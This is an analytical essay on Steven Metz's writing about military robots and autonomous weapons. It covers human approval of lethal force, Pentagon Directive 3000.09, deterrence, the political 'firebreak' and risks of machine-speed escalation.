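# Steven Metz on autonomous weapons, human control and strategic stability

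## Steven Metz and his writing on military technology before 2014

Steven Metz (born 1956) is an American writer on military strategy who spent much of his career at the Strategic Studies Institute (SSI) of the US Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania. He specialises in insurgency, American defence policy and the future of warfare. As part of his work on future warfare, he has written briefly and at long intervals about robots and other weapons that can act with little or no human direction. The main questions here are whether such weapons strengthen or weaken deterrence, whether a person must approve each use of force, and whether states could limit the weapons by agreement.

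Metz joined SSI in 1993, according to the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Its undated biography lists him as SSI's director of research and, before that, as Henry L. Stimson Professor of Military Studies and chairman of the regional strategy department. He also taught at the Air War College and the Army's Command and General Staff College, and wrote a weekly column for the international affairs publication World Politics Review. The Online Books Page, a University of Pennsylvania catalogue, describes him as a former professor at the Army War College. His current post, if any, is unclear.

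### Terms

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it can fire without that person's consent.

Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing an opponent that the action would do it more harm than good. The opponent has to believe that the other side has the will to fight as well as the means, and much of what Metz wrote in the 1990s depends on that point. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. Strategic stability is crisis stability between major, usually nuclear, powers, together with little incentive to race for new arms. A weapon that its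 owner can use more freely may strengthen deterrence but weaken crisis stability by tempting the owner to use it early.

### The revolution in military affairs

Metz came to the subject through a 1990s debate over the "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), the idea that new technology, combined with new concepts and organisations, changes how wars are fought. Soviet analysts led by Marshal N.V. Ogarkov developed the idea from the late 1970s. American strategists took it up in earnest after the 1991 Gulf War made quick victories with few casualties seem likely.

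Writers disagreed about what counted as a revolution in military affairs. The defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich looked for a dramatic jump in combat effectiveness, often tenfold or more, and found ten cases since the 14th century. The futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler required a change of civilisation and found two, the agricultural and the industrial. Mazarr's *The Revolution in Military Affairs* (1994), published by SSI, offered the idea as a framework for defence planning. Others thought the idea was oversold. *Signs of a Revolution*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, objected that the word "revolution" wrongly implied sudden change and that some of its advocates exaggerated.

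Metz wrote his first two monographs on the subject with James Kievit, an Army lieutenant colonel and fellow analyst at SSI. They accepted that large changes were under way but complained that hardly anyone had asked whether the United States wanted them. In *The Revolution in Military Affairs and Conflict Short of War*, Metz and Kievit (1994) observed that most attention had gone to the opportunities and little to the risks, costs and side effects. The monograph dealt with terrorism, insurgency, drug trafficking and peace enforcement, where they expected technology to help less than in conventional battle.

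A year later, in *Strategy and the Revolution in Military Affairs*, Metz and Kievit (1995) tried to supply the theory they thought the debate lacked. They divided revolutions into minor and major ones. A minor revolution usually takes less than a decade, mainly affects the battlefield, and is open to deliberate control. A major one grows out of many technological, economic and social changes at once, and strategists can only adapt to it. Metz and Kievit expected robotics and "psychotechnology" (means of manipulating perceptions and beliefs) to drive the next minor revolution, but they also listed both among the forces behind a possible major one. The classification matters for whether anyone could hold robotic weapons back because, in their view, a state can pass up some minor revolutions without undue risk but cannot ignore a major one.

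By 2000 Metz, now writing alone, thought the official view of the revolution in military affairs was too cautious. In *Armed Conflict in the 21st Century*, Metz (2000) suggested that American military thinking was too narrow and that the information revolution would bring political, social and ethical change as well as new equipment. In *The Next Twist of the RMA*, an article in the War College's journal *Parameters*, Metz (2000) divided the revolution in military affairs into two phases. In the first, which he called conservative, armed forces use digital technology to do familiar things better. The second might transform the nature of war and the way armed forces fight it. Most of what he wrote about robots concerns this second phase.

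### What the robots would do

The robots Metz and Kievit described in 1994 mostly watch and search. They include robotic guards for military and commercial installations, swarms of tiny remote-controlled detectors that could search a ship for drugs, and "bugs", part machine and part organism, that would seek out and kill narcotic plants. The most military example is a peace operation in which a commander might separate two hostile forces with a strip of land full of sensors or robotic patrols, and enforce the separation with precision weapons fired from a distance. Fewer peacekeepers would die, so the force would be more likely to stay until the parties reached a settlement. Metz and Kievit do not say whether a person or a machine would decide to fire.

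In 1995, Metz and Kievit reported a view common among analysts that the revolution in military affairs would come in two stages, the first with "smart" weapons and the second with "brilliant" ones "able to make sophisticated decisions about when and how to act". That description is close to the modern definition of an autonomous weapon, though they gave it only a sentence. They also recommended a shift toward robotics and other second-stage technologies to prepare for war with an equally advanced opponent, against whom sending conventional forces might be impossible.

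In his *Parameters* article, Metz expected military robots to start with dangerous or tedious jobs such as clearing mines, evacuating casualties under fire and working in contaminated areas. The "real breakthrough and decision point" would come once they were good enough for combat. It would come last on land, the hardest environment for an autonomous system. Metz drew on the analyst Martin Libicki's idea of "fire ant warfare", in which many small, fairly simple weapons and sensors swarm a large, complex weapon. He also speculated about killer robots the size of a grain of sand that could hunt down an enemy leader and leave everyone else alone.

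Some of this was far from anything that existed in 2000. Metz marked much of it as conjecture and relied largely on other people's forecasts for evidence.

### Force that is easier to use

The 1994 monograph contains a long fictional history, written as if in 2010. In it, after a run of failures abroad during the 1990s, a small group of officials decides that the United States needs a completely new approach and wins over the president elected in 2000. New technology makes preemption "quick, covert, usually successful, and politically acceptable", so the country starts killing terrorists before they act and gradually stops working with allies. The greatest success is a 2005 operation in Cuba, in which American agencies take over the island's communications, broadcast faked footage of rebel leaders and put sedatives in the food supply. But St. Louis later needs decades of reconstruction after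 an attack, the mind-altering drugs turn up in American schools, and people within the security services form a political party that intimidates the existing ones.

Metz and Kievit call the scenario "not a prediction and certainly not a preference". They use it to trace how one change might lead to another, and they say those connections matter more than its probability. The scenario is about what a government might do once force becomes easy to use and hard to see, by whatever means. Robots barely figure in it, apart from some robotic medical and humanitarian relief. Metz and Kievit include whether military innovation makes conflict more or less likely among the topics they want researched, but they offer no answer.

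In 1995 Metz and Kievit treated the same property of the new weapons as an advantage. Two of their four reasons for pursuing the revolution concerned the political use of force. They argued that a military built around precise, long-distance strikes would lose fewer of its own people and do less incidental damage, which would make it "more politically usable". They added that the revolution "could" augment deterrence as a result. In their account, recent enemies of the United States other than the Soviet Union, from Ho Chi Minh to Saddam Hussein, knew that they were weaker, but many expected American politics to limit the use of American power. If technology loosened those political constraints, such leaders would have more reason to expect punishment. This argument concerned regional aggressors, not a nuclear rival.

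They weighed this against several risks. Military dominance might lead the United States to neglect its economic and political power. Other countries would probably see an America that no longer needed allies as more dangerous. Foreign leaders might also wonder why the only superpower wanted radically better forces when it faced no clear threat, and improve their own forces in response. Americans, sure of their own good intentions, would see that response as hostile. The result could be a spiral of misperception and an arms race in quality rather than numbers. They left policymakers to decide whether to accept that risk.

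Metz and Kievit also see a danger in timing. A state that achieves a military breakthrough has its greatest advantage before others respond. Unless its leaders show restraint, they may be tempted to fight while the advantage lasts, and rivals who see the breakthrough coming may be tempted to attack first. Metz and Kievit cite Hitler, who believed that Germany's edge over France and Russia would only shrink with time. This danger resembles crisis instability, but they describe a window of months or years in an arms programme, whereas crisis stability concerns the incentives inside a single confrontation. Their argument is about military revolutions in general, and they make no separate case about robots.

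Metz's writing in 2000 is more favorable to usable force. He argued in *Parameters* that leaders still needed force but could no longer easily rouse the passion that total war requires, so they needed ways to coerce an enemy's elite without wrecking the country. Very precise weapons might provide one. In a monograph the same year, he called for speed in politics as well as in the field. Tagarev's short review of the monograph, *The Information Revolution and Post-Modern Warfare*, reports Metz's view that rapid deployment cannot make up for time spent building consensus. This view is in slight tension with the 1994 scenario, in which a government that no longer needs its allies' consent goes badly astray.

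### American values

The 1994 monograph discusses this point most fully. Metz and Kievit worry about privacy, asking whether Americans abroad who were given an electronic locator, so that the government could evacuate them in an emergency, could be sure that it worked only abroad. They also worry about killing, and consider a beam weapon that disables the electronics of a suspected drug smuggler's aircraft. Its advantage over a missile is deniability, but the smugglers would soon work out what was happening. That would leave only the American public to deceive, because they would regard the downing as an execution without trial. Metz and Kievit conclude that "an ethical and political revolution may be necessary to make a military revolution".

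In their scenario, that revolution happens. The reformers convince the president that traditional ethics are an obstacle, then set about changing public attitudes to privacy and national sovereignty rather than giving up the weapons. Metz and Kievit thought something similar could happen without a plan, through a series of small and apparently harmless steps. They wanted an open debate beforehand that included the armed forces but was not limited to them.

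In the 1995 monograph, Metz and Kievit returned to privacy and also asked whether armed forces would still need discipline and personal bravery if people fought from computer terminals. They suspected the answer might be no, and wanted the implications explored before it was too late to turn back. Neither monograph lists robots among the technologies that might offend American values. Metz made that connection in *Parameters*, where he wrote that the tiny robots that could find an enemy leader raised the issue of assassination, which a presidential directive prohibited outside declared war. He thought having the means might force Americans to reconsider the rule.

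### Who approves the shot

In one paragraph of his 2000 article, Metz discussed whether a human should approve each use of force, a question that neither the 1994 nor the 1995 monograph addresses. "The idea of a killing system without direct human control is frightening," he wrote, and he expected the rules for robotic warfare to be extremely contentious for that reason. He asked how much autonomy a robot should have to engage targets, and whether programming it in advance would be enough or a person would have to give final approval to shoot, an arrangement now called a human in the loop. He did not mention the intermediate option, in which a person supervises the robot and can intervene.

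In the same paragraph, Metz also asks whether an American force with robots, and so with far fewer casualties, could still fight alongside allies that had no robots. He asks whether the United States should try to control the spread of military robots, and whether it could, given that private companies would do most of the development. He also asks whether a fully robotic force should be the ultimate goal. He answers none of these questions, though his remark about private companies gives a reason to doubt that controls would work. His question about control concerns American efforts to stop the technology spreading, which is a narrower matter than arms control, where states agree to limits on themselves.

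He was willing to reject a technology he thought bad enough. In the next paragraph he says that, barring some fundamental change in world security, any developments in psychotechnology "should be eschewed", although he and Kievit had called for research on it in 1994. He made no such recommendation about robots, and he closed the article hoping that Americans' talent for mastering technology would keep them from falling behind. He also predicted in the article that future wars might be "decided in days, hours, or even minutes". A person would have little time to approve each shot at that speed, but Metz did not connect this prediction to his discussion of robots.

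Metz returned to the subject in "The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming", an essay that the Strategic Studies Institute dates to December 10, 2014. Landpower is the US Army's term for what ground forces can achieve. The essay opens with a pattern he had described in 2000, that armed forces first use a new technology to improve their existing methods. He also takes up the question of human approval again in the essay. In his writing of 2014 and 2015, he returns to an older question from his monographs with Kievit, about what happens to deterrence and to decisions about war when force becomes easier to use.

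## Metz in 2014 on when a machine may use force without human approval

Metz (2014), in *The Landpower Robot Revolution Is Coming*, began with the history of other weapons. Armies first put firearms among their pikemen, used tanks as moving pillboxes for infantry attacks, and sent aircraft out to scout as cavalry had done. Even the first atomic bombs were used like ordinary bombs, only to greater effect. He argued that each technology brought a revolution only after people worked out new ways to use it and new kinds of unit to suit it, and he expected the same of robots.

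The pattern fits his cases, but he chose only weapons that led to a revolution. His history gives an army good reason to experiment early, but it is weaker support for his certainty that "a revolution will happen", especially since he thought its course was unpredictable and allowed for dead ends.

Metz thought robots might solve two problems for the US Army. The first was how to stay in a foreign country for a long time and over a wide area with a force small enough not to antagonise the population and cheap enough to keep there. The second was how to survive against enemies with plenty of sensors and precision weapons. On the second problem, he quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who argued that cheap uncrewed machines could give American forces large numbers again, partly because commanders can expose these machines to more risk. Metz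 added that robots would help only if the Army also developed the concepts and organisations to use them well.

### The mix of people and robots

Metz thought the right mix of robots and people depended on the operation and on what the robots could do. He expected counterinsurgency, peacekeeping and stabilisation (restoring order after fighting) to need many robots and few people, because those missions call for a constant presence over months or years. Robots could watch a huge city where insurgents would otherwise move unseen. Insurgents would also have fewer Americans to kill, and so be less able to wear down American will. Other missions, such as an assault on a defended position or work in an area contaminated by a nuclear attack, might need no people on the spot.

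The mix of people and robots could also change during an operation. Metz describes a force that starts with mostly robots to suppress resistance, brings in people to build relationships with the population, then returns to robots for the long term. He asks what should prompt a commander to switch. He does not discuss the possibility that, if people are needed to win the population's confidence, that confidence may fade once they leave and armed machines take over their patrols.

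Metz also wondered what kind of people such a force would need. Remote operators would not have to meet a field soldier's standards of age and fitness, so the Army could recruit more widely. It could even have separate branches for the two groups, though he thought it would be hard to make them one team. The Pentagon is now considering this question. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on plans for a headquarters to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes by October 2027. The memo set a deadline of December 4, 2026 for directing the services on career fields in robotics. Metz expected this order of events, with the drones first and the organisation afterwards. He had wondered whether Army schools and laboratories, mavericks, companies or America's enemies would lead the change, but in this case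 the push came from the defense secretary.

### The argument about autonomy

In 2000 Metz asked whether a person should have to give final approval to shoot, and in 2014 he gave a partial answer. He began with the view he opposed, that a human must always be in the loop when a robot uses deadly force, and traced it largely to science fiction about machines that turn on their makers. This account of the opposing view is thin, because it leaves out the law of war and the question of who is accountable for a wrongful killing.

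His own argument has four steps:

1. Whatever the merits of the rule in theory, nobody has followed it for a century. Mines, booby traps and improvised bombs in effect make "kill" decisions by design, and no person authorises the particular death.
2. Some decisions to shoot may come too quickly for a person to make, above all when robots fight robots.
3. Armed forces will therefore have to design algorithms that determine when a robot may use force on its own, "like it or not".
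4. There may be no single right threshold. How high to set the bar may depend on the mission, the operating environment, the nature of the enemy and political guidance.

Metz asserts the first three steps and puts the fourth more cautiously. A variable bar commits him to little, because a high enough bar amounts to keeping a human in the loop for that mission, and he never says which missions should have a high bar. He also doesn't say who should set it, beyond the reference to political guidance. As in 2000, he does not discuss keeping a human on the loop.

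### Mines as a precedent

Mines show that armies have long accepted weapons that kill without a specific order. But a mine explodes under whoever steps on it, and the only choices are where and when a person lays it. A robot that selects targets by telling one passer-by from another does something new, and the long use of mines is no evidence that it would do this well. Improvised bombs are also a poor example, because a person watching from nearby sets many of them off.

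Metz could turn the first objection around by arguing that armies that tolerate mines, which cannot tell a soldier from a child, should find it easier to accept a robot that can. That would be a fair reply if the two weapons were otherwise alike, but a robot moves and can meet people its commander never thought about. A mine stays where it is, so soldiers can map it, fence it off and later remove it.

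Many states have also decided the precedent was a mistake. More than 160 joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines, although the United States never did and several of Russia's neighbours announced in 2025 that they would leave. The convention bans mines that a victim sets off but permits those that a soldier detonates on command. The states that joined therefore objected to much the same feature that Metz cites as normal, the lack of a human decision at the moment of killing, although they did not ban anti-vehicle mines.

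### Speed, and the enemy's robots

The argument from speed is stronger, at least in missile defence. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to several missiles at once. The incoming objects are clearly weapons, nobody is aboard them, and hesitation could kill the crew. A patrol in an occupied town, by contrast, usually has time to look again, call out a warning or back away, and its main difficulty is working out who the people in front of it are.

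Using robots for the patrol weakens the case further. Soldiers sometimes shoot quickly because waiting could get them killed. A robot can wait and risk being hit, and the passage Metz quotes from Scharre counts this tolerance of risk among the main advantages of having nobody on board. Speed matters again when the robot is protecting people nearby. Still, Metz's argument from speed is weakest for most of the missions where he wanted the most robots. A lost radio link would be a better reason for autonomy on a long patrol, but he does not mention it.

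Metz expected enemies to have robots too, since most innovation in robotics came from private companies, and he warned that enemy robots might sometimes be better than American ones. American units would have to protect, recover and repair their machines. He asked whether it would make sense to give a robot full autonomy to destroy other robots but not humans.

Metz left the question open, but the rule he describes would limit autonomy to roughly the cases where the argument from speed holds. The one obstacle he saw was that people and robots might become hard to tell apart, either because designers make robots more human-like or because humans and machines merge. A more ordinary problem is that a self-driving truck looks much like one with a driver. Another is that a robot worth destroying may be close to civilians.

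### An illustration

In an invented example of how a variable bar might work, a stabilisation unit of 60 armed robots and 12 soldiers patrols a town. Its commander sets three rules. The robots may fire at once on drones flying at the unit's base, while a soldier watches and can stop the firing. They may follow armed men and call out warnings, but a soldier must approve any shot. When they face a crowd, they may not fire at all and must withdraw or wait for a soldier to arrive.

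These rules use all four of Metz's conditions, and they seem sensible as long as the situations don't overlap. But a drone shot down over a market can kill people below, the armed men may be the local police, and someone in the crowd may have a grenade. The machine has to determine which rule applies before it can follow one, and that is itself a judgment about the use of force.

The number of robots per soldier is also a problem. If each robot asks for a decision once an hour, the soldiers receive a request every minute, day and night. They will soon either approve requests without much thought or ask the commander to let the robots do more without approval. Metz treats the mix of people and robots and the degree of autonomy as separate questions, but having few people in a force creates pressure for more autonomy, whether or not anyone has decided that more is wise.

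### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon already had a policy on these weapons when Metz wrote, though he does not mention it. Ashton Carter, the deputy defense secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Garamone's official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), also described the core as unchanged. The 2023 text can therefore be fairly compared with Metz's 2014 essay.

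The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that the people in charge of a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use, but not that a person approve each shot. Even specialists have misread the policy. In 2021, a colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that a human had to authorise the engagement at some point. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called him "simply wrong". The word "appropriate" allows something close to Metz's variable bar.

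The directive sets out an approval procedure, which his essay does not. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects can skip both reviews. For bases and crewed ships or vehicles, this exemption covers only defense against attacks that are "time-critical" or that come in overwhelming numbers. The department thus accepts the argument from speed, but only in the easiest case, where a person supervises the weapon and the target is a machine. The directive also excludes mines, so it does not support treating them as a precedent for robots.

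In the invented town, the rule for drones would probably qualify for the exemption. The rule for armed men would too, as long as a soldier chose the particular men, because the weapon would then count as semi-autonomous. A robot told to shoot anyone carrying a rifle would need both reviews, because the instruction gives only a general class of target and leaves the robot to pick the individuals. A robot that decided on its own to use tear gas on a crowd would also need both, because the exemption for non-lethal weapons covers only certain kinds of force against objects.

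Metz and the directive differ most on what should happen when the mission, environment or enemy changes. Metz treats such a change as a reason to adjust the threshold for letting a machine use force without human approval. Under the directive, a substantial change in a weapon's missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures can require a new review by the same senior officials. A weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions. These requirements give human judgment a definite place in planning, even when nobody approves the shot. They also slow adaptation, which would be a real disadvantage in the kind of operation Metz describes, where the force changes its character from one phase to the next.

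This text may no longer be current. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's second name since September 2025), still showed the 2023 version. It is unclear whether the department has replaced it since. The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition.

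### The case for human approval

The case for requiring human approval is strongest for weapons aimed at people. Before attacking a person, a soldier has to judge whether that person is a fighter, whether he is wounded or trying to surrender, and whether the attack would do too much harm to others. Seeing a rifle on a camera feed doesn't answer any of these questions. A soldier who must approve the shot can consider the particular person and circumstances and refuse, while an officer who set a threshold for firing weeks earlier was judging a type of situation and could not see the exceptions. If the threshold is bad, every robot with the same software will make the same mistake until someone notices.

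Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) urged governments to resist weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The AI company Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its products in such weapons. Human Rights Watch also reported that a January 2026 Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. If so, the memo conflicts with the 2023 directive, which remained on the official list months later.

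One objection to this case is that approval can be a formality. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. A soldier who sees only what such software presents may be approving a choice that the machine has already made. This is a serious problem, but it is a reason to give the soldier more time and information, and it does not show that approval is useless. Another objection is that frightened soldiers also kill the wrong people, and that a machine, which feels no fear, might do better. That may well be true of a machine that holds its fire, but it is much less clear for one that has to decide whom to shoot.

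Metz's argument defeats a rule that a person must approve every use of force, since such a rule would leave a ship defenceless against a volley of missiles. But it does little to justify a robot that chooses human targets in a town. He did not claim that it justified one, and his question about robots and humans suggests he saw a possible distinction between the two cases.

American politicians are now arguing over where to draw such lines. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week after the presidential order. He warned that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if the new text limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Arizona's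 other senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" leaves Metz's question partly open, because it could describe either an officer who sets the threshold in advance or a soldier who approves each shot.

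## Metz in 2014 and 2015 on robots, deterrence and the decision to go to war

In his 2014 essay, Metz discussed a president's decision to deploy robots under his fourth question, about their effect on American national security policy. He thought a future president would probably find it easier to deploy a force made up mostly or wholly of robots, and to keep it in the field for a long time. He wrote that this "could help with deterrence and crisis containment", but that it could also tempt a president into conflicts that the United States would otherwise avoid.

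Metz says much more about the temptation than about the benefit, which he states in one sentence and does not explain. He does not repeat the argument he and Kievit made in 1995, that regional aggressors counted on American politics to limit American power, though it would fit here.

### The firebreak

Metz uses the word "firebreak", a cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading, for the obstacles that the founders of the United States deliberately put in the way of using force. He does not list them, but the obvious ones are Congress's powers to declare war and to pay for armies. Robots would leave those powers intact but weaken the political obstacle, which is that a president who sends soldiers has to answer for their deaths.

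Metz says that robots, "like airpower", will erode the firebreak, and the comparison is a good one. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little risk of casualties. A future administration could make the same argument about robots fighting on the ground.

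Metz is sure about the erosion but leaves open whether it would be good. A president who can act easily can also act in time to stop a massacre. He names two possible harms, terrorist attacks on Americans and quagmires, but doesn't say how robots would lead to them. Gartzke (2019) offers an explanation for the terrorist attacks in *Blood and robots*, arguing that war works as a political tool because it hurts, so an enemy who finds only machines on the battlefield has more reason to attack civilians.

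Metz liked that robots would leave insurgents fewer Americans to kill, but this advantage also creates the danger of quagmires. Casualties are one reason governments ask whether a war is worth continuing. A robotic force that suffers few casualties could stay for years without achieving anything.

Metz's argument rests on the absence of soldiers, not on autonomy, so a remotely operated machine would weaken the firebreak as much as one that picks its own targets. Metz therefore takes a position in the essay on how uncrewed forces affect deterrence, but no separate position on the effect of autonomous weapons.

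### Nuclear war among other states

A year later, in *Thinking About Catastrophe*, Metz (2015) argued that American nuclear strategy was too narrow because it concentrated on deterring hostile nuclear states, preventing proliferation and keeping nuclear weapons from terrorists. He wanted the Army to prepare also for the aftermath of a nuclear war between other countries and for the collapse of a nuclear-armed state.

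Metz thought such a war might begin with a brittle regime. Its rulers face protests, a divided elite and discontented armed forces, and they fear the armed forces most. They distrust reform, because many dictators who tried it ended up dead or in exile. They can repress their opponents, or pick a quarrel abroad to rally the public and turn the army's attention outward. Argentina's military rulers tried such a quarrel in 1982 by seizing the Falkland Islands. Metz warned that among nuclear states, the neighbours might respond in kind until frightened governments saw a nuclear strike as their only chance of survival. Such a war might also grow out of a civil war, since a faction facing annihilation might use nuclear weapons or sell them.

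Metz considered North Korea the state most likely to use a nuclear weapon. He wanted the United States to declare that any such use would lead to occupation and regime change. He wrote that deterrence "requires capability, communication, and credibility", and that the Army could make the threat more credible by showing it could occupy and stabilise the country.

This advice is hard to reconcile with his account of brittle regimes. A threat of removal works best on rulers who expect to survive if they comply, but the rulers he describes may expect to fall anyway. The threat would also give them no reason to hold back their other weapons once they had used one. Still, a clear warning might deter a regime that was tempted to use a single weapon and hoped to go unpunished.

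Metz mentions autonomous systems only once in the essay, when he recommends research on how best to use them in operations after a nuclear exchange. He does not ask whether robots would make the threat to occupy North Korea more believable, although his 2014 essay implies that they would make a long occupation easier to sustain.

### Escalation at machine speed

Neither essay discusses accidental escalation between machines, weapons that create pressure to strike first, or AI in nuclear command. The 2015 essay comes close to the problem of striking first when it describes frightened governments, but their fear comes from a political crisis rather than a new weapon. Few others were writing about these dangers at the time. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) complained that the subject had still received little systematic attention.

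The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out much of the case in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, bases the argument on two features of autonomous weapons. They may act faster than other weapons, and they may leave people with less control over choices on the battlefield. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports his view that fighting at machine speed can win a conflict sooner but can also lose it sooner. A government that might lose within hours has a reason to attack first, which makes a crisis less stable.

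Speed also leaves less time to correct mistakes. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish accidental escalation, in which a state takes an escalatory action it didn't intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which it acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses an opponent's red line.

Suppose two countries post armed robots along a disputed border. A robot on one side mistakes a flare for a missile and fires, which is an accident. The robots opposite have orders to destroy the source of any shot, and in doing so they kill three officers in a command vehicle parked beside it. Their response is inadvertent escalation, because they did what their owners wanted but nobody had foreseen the result. Several more exchanges could follow before either government hears of the flare. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that some writers call this kind of spiral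 a "flash war".

Metz discussed most of the elements of this argument in 2014, including enemy robots and fights too fast for human approval. But he did not connect them to his hope that robots would help contain crises, even though a robotic force that a president sends to calm a border could start the shooting there.

Metz worried about a president who would find it too easy to choose war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) warn that automated self-defence could in effect leave the decision to start an armed conflict to a machine. For instance, autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles could meet and respond to each other, starting the fighting before the president had decided anything.

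The nuclear version of the argument is about second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might threaten it. Drones and linked sensors could track missile launchers on land and submarines at sea, and a state that feared losing these weapons might use them first. Fast conventional warfare could also push governments to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land, or to let commanders fire without new orders.

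Early warning is also a worry, because engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a malfunction had caused a warning of American missiles. An officer with more faith in the system might have passed the warning on.

Horowitz considers the opposing arguments. A mobile launcher that has been found may move before a missile arrives. Armed forces want weapons that work and dislike giving up control of them. Faster detection might even give leaders more time to think. He concludes that states with more confidence in their second strike are less likely to automate in dangerous ways, but concedes that there is hardly any evidence yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) acknowledges that several governments have given assurances about keeping AI out of launch decisions, but doubts that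 every nuclear power will do so.

Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted to automate, and Metz also mentions both in his 2015 essay. Horowitz and colleagues add that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Metz's beleaguered ruler, who fears his own army above all, has this motive. Metz's account of brittle regimes therefore gives a political reason to expect risky automation in the states least able to manage it, though he does not draw this conclusion himself.

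### Whether robots can show resolve

Another objection concerns the deterrent effect itself. Gartzke starts from the idea that two rivals could usually avoid war by agreeing at the outset to the settlement that fighting would eventually produce. They often fail to agree because each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and determination, and it then takes fighting to show who was bluffing.

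A battle between robot armies would show which side had the better machines but little about how much either side was willing to suffer, unless the machines were very expensive compared with what was at stake. Gartzke contrasts this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight their war on a computer and then kill the people it counts as casualties. That war tests each side's willingness to suffer but not its military strength. He expects automation to make conflicts more frequent and less decisive.

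The same problem arises before any fighting. American soldiers stationed in an allied country deter invasion partly because an invader would have to kill some of them and would expect the United States to respond. An invader who had to destroy 200 robots instead might reasonably expect a milder response.

Whether this defeats Metz's claim depends on what the opponent doubts. Robots make a threat more believable to an opponent who thinks the United States would not accept the casualties needed to carry it out, because fewer American soldiers would be at risk. But if the opponent suspects that the United States does not care enough about the dispute, sending machines in place of soldiers may confirm the suspicion. In 1995, Metz and Kievit dealt only with the doubt about casualties. Robots may therefore be more useful for threatening a weak aggressor than for reassuring an ally who faces a strong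 one.

A wargame at RAND, an American research institute, partly supports the objection. Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. They also found that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment, which counts against the objection.

The players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, much as a driver in a game of chicken might take his hands off the wheel. This may impress the opponent, but it gives up some of the control that both sides need to stop. During play, the speed of autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation. A single game can show that such escalation is plausible but not how likely it is, so the result is limited evidence against both benefits Metz hoped for, deterrence and crisis containment.

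### Evidence on the temptation to use force

Nine months after Metz's essay, his institute published a study that tested the temptation. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited more than 3,000 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of 12 invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen, with roughly 300 readers per story. The stories combined three kinds of force (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) with four purposes: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killings, and protecting a government from violent overthrow.

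Readers supported drone strikes more than ground troops for all four purposes. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except for stopping mass killings. But the differences were small: average support for using drones was just below "somewhat approve", and changing the weapon lowered it only slightly. Support differed between drones and ground troops about as much as it did between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public but would probably not make an unpopular war popular.

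This supports a modest form of Metz's claim about temptation. Piloted air strikes also drew more support than ground troops, which fits his remark that airpower had already worn away some of the firebreak. The experiment is a weaker guide to the quagmires he feared, because it measured approval of an attack before it began. A public that barely prefers drones at the start might tolerate their use for much longer than it would tolerate a steady run of soldiers' deaths.

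Metz was also writing about presidents, who do not need majority support for every operation. Lin-Greenberg, whose wargames are described below, cites earlier research that found the same preference for drones among presidents and national security officials.

Metz considered only American presidents, but foreign leaders may feel the same temptation. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, models a confrontation between major powers over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising the political rewards. Each effect would give America's competitors slightly more reason to attack, though none is certain.

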